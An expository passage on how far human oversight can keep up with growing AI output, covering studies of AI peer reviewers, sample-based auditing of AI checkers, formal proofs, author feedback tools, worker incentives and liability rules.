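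Tests of AI reviewers have so far had mixed results. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in ten repeated reviews for 56.5% of papers. That is better than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would match itself in all ten reviews for about the same share of papers. Consistency also doesn't show accuracy, since a reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent but useless.

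A randomised experiment at another large machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, compared reviewers who were allowed some AI help with reviewers who were told to use none (Dudík 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Scores, decisions and confidence were almost the same, and reviews from the group allowed to use AI were 5.5% to 7% longer. The result is reassuring about limited help, but 22.5% of survey respondents in the no-AI group said they had used AI anyway, which would have made any difference between the groups look smaller.

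In a trial, TMLR is adding one AI review to each paper's usual human reviews. The AI review covers only whether the claims are sound, and editors can compare it with the human reviews. At CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, committee members will read AI-written summaries and reject 40% to 50% of papers before full review, according to Crichton (2026). A summary that leaves out a paper's best idea could get the paper rejected, and the committee would probably never find out. The organisers could measure how often this happens by sending a random 5% of the papers marked for rejection to full review.

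The same method works for any AI checker. If people examine 300 of the results it has approved and find no errors, they can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of its approvals are wrong. This takes 25 hours for invoices at five minutes each, but 1,500 hours for research papers at five hours each. No amount of time would be enough to check forecasts of the economy in 2040. An AI checker can let human experts oversee more work, but people can't confirm that it is reliable on work they have no way to judge.

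### Ways to add capacity

Better tests help most where output is growing fast. After output doubles in Gan's example, programs check 40 of 200 results and people check another 40. If better tests let programs check 120, people can still check 40 of the remaining 80, and the checked share rises from 40% to 80%. Gan's formula gives only 70% because it doesn't account for people focusing on the results that programs leave unchecked.

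Formal proof reduces the work of human oversight the most. A conference like STOC could ask for machine-checked versions of AI-written proofs, which have become much easier to produce. Reviewers would then have to read only the theorem and its definitions, and decide whether the result matters. Engineers can also prove that a program meets its specification, but this requires a precise statement of what the program should do, and nobody can write an equivalent statement for a marketing plan.

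Tools that shorten review affect κ, and one that halves the human effort per result fully offsets a doubling of output. Some tools catch errors before anyone else sees the work. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback on drafts. When the ICML conference offered it, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond, but reviewers don't have to find the gaps that authors have already closed.

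Huang and colleagues show that workers who get better at checking AI output may hand over more work than their employer would like, so a weak checking tool can leave the employer worse off. In their example, a worker who loses 14 points if a task fails does it by hand, because that takes only 1.25 points of effort and the AI is ten percentage points more likely to fail. If the employer provides a tool that catches a fifth of the AI's errors for 0.05 points of effort, the worker does better by handing the task over. But the success rate then falls from 75% to about 70%, and the employer ends up 0.9 points worse off. The tool would have to catch about a third of the errors before the employer gained.

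Liability rules could change the worker's or the firm's choice. In this example, the worker would go back to doing the task by hand if they lost about 24 points for a failure instead of 14. But Huang and colleagues warn that changing workers' incentives can help the employer over one range and hurt it over another. Wu argues that making firms liable for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage. Wu also wants public money for shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries.

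Liability doesn't create experts in the short run. It would mostly lead firms to release less unchecked work, or to keep people doing the tasks that are hardest to check. It also works best where harm appears quickly and can be traced to its source. Insurers could price the risk of an AI system that processes invoices, because they could estimate its failure rate from past invoices. They would have much less evidence about a system that advises on mergers, where each case is different and it can take years to see that a deal was bad.
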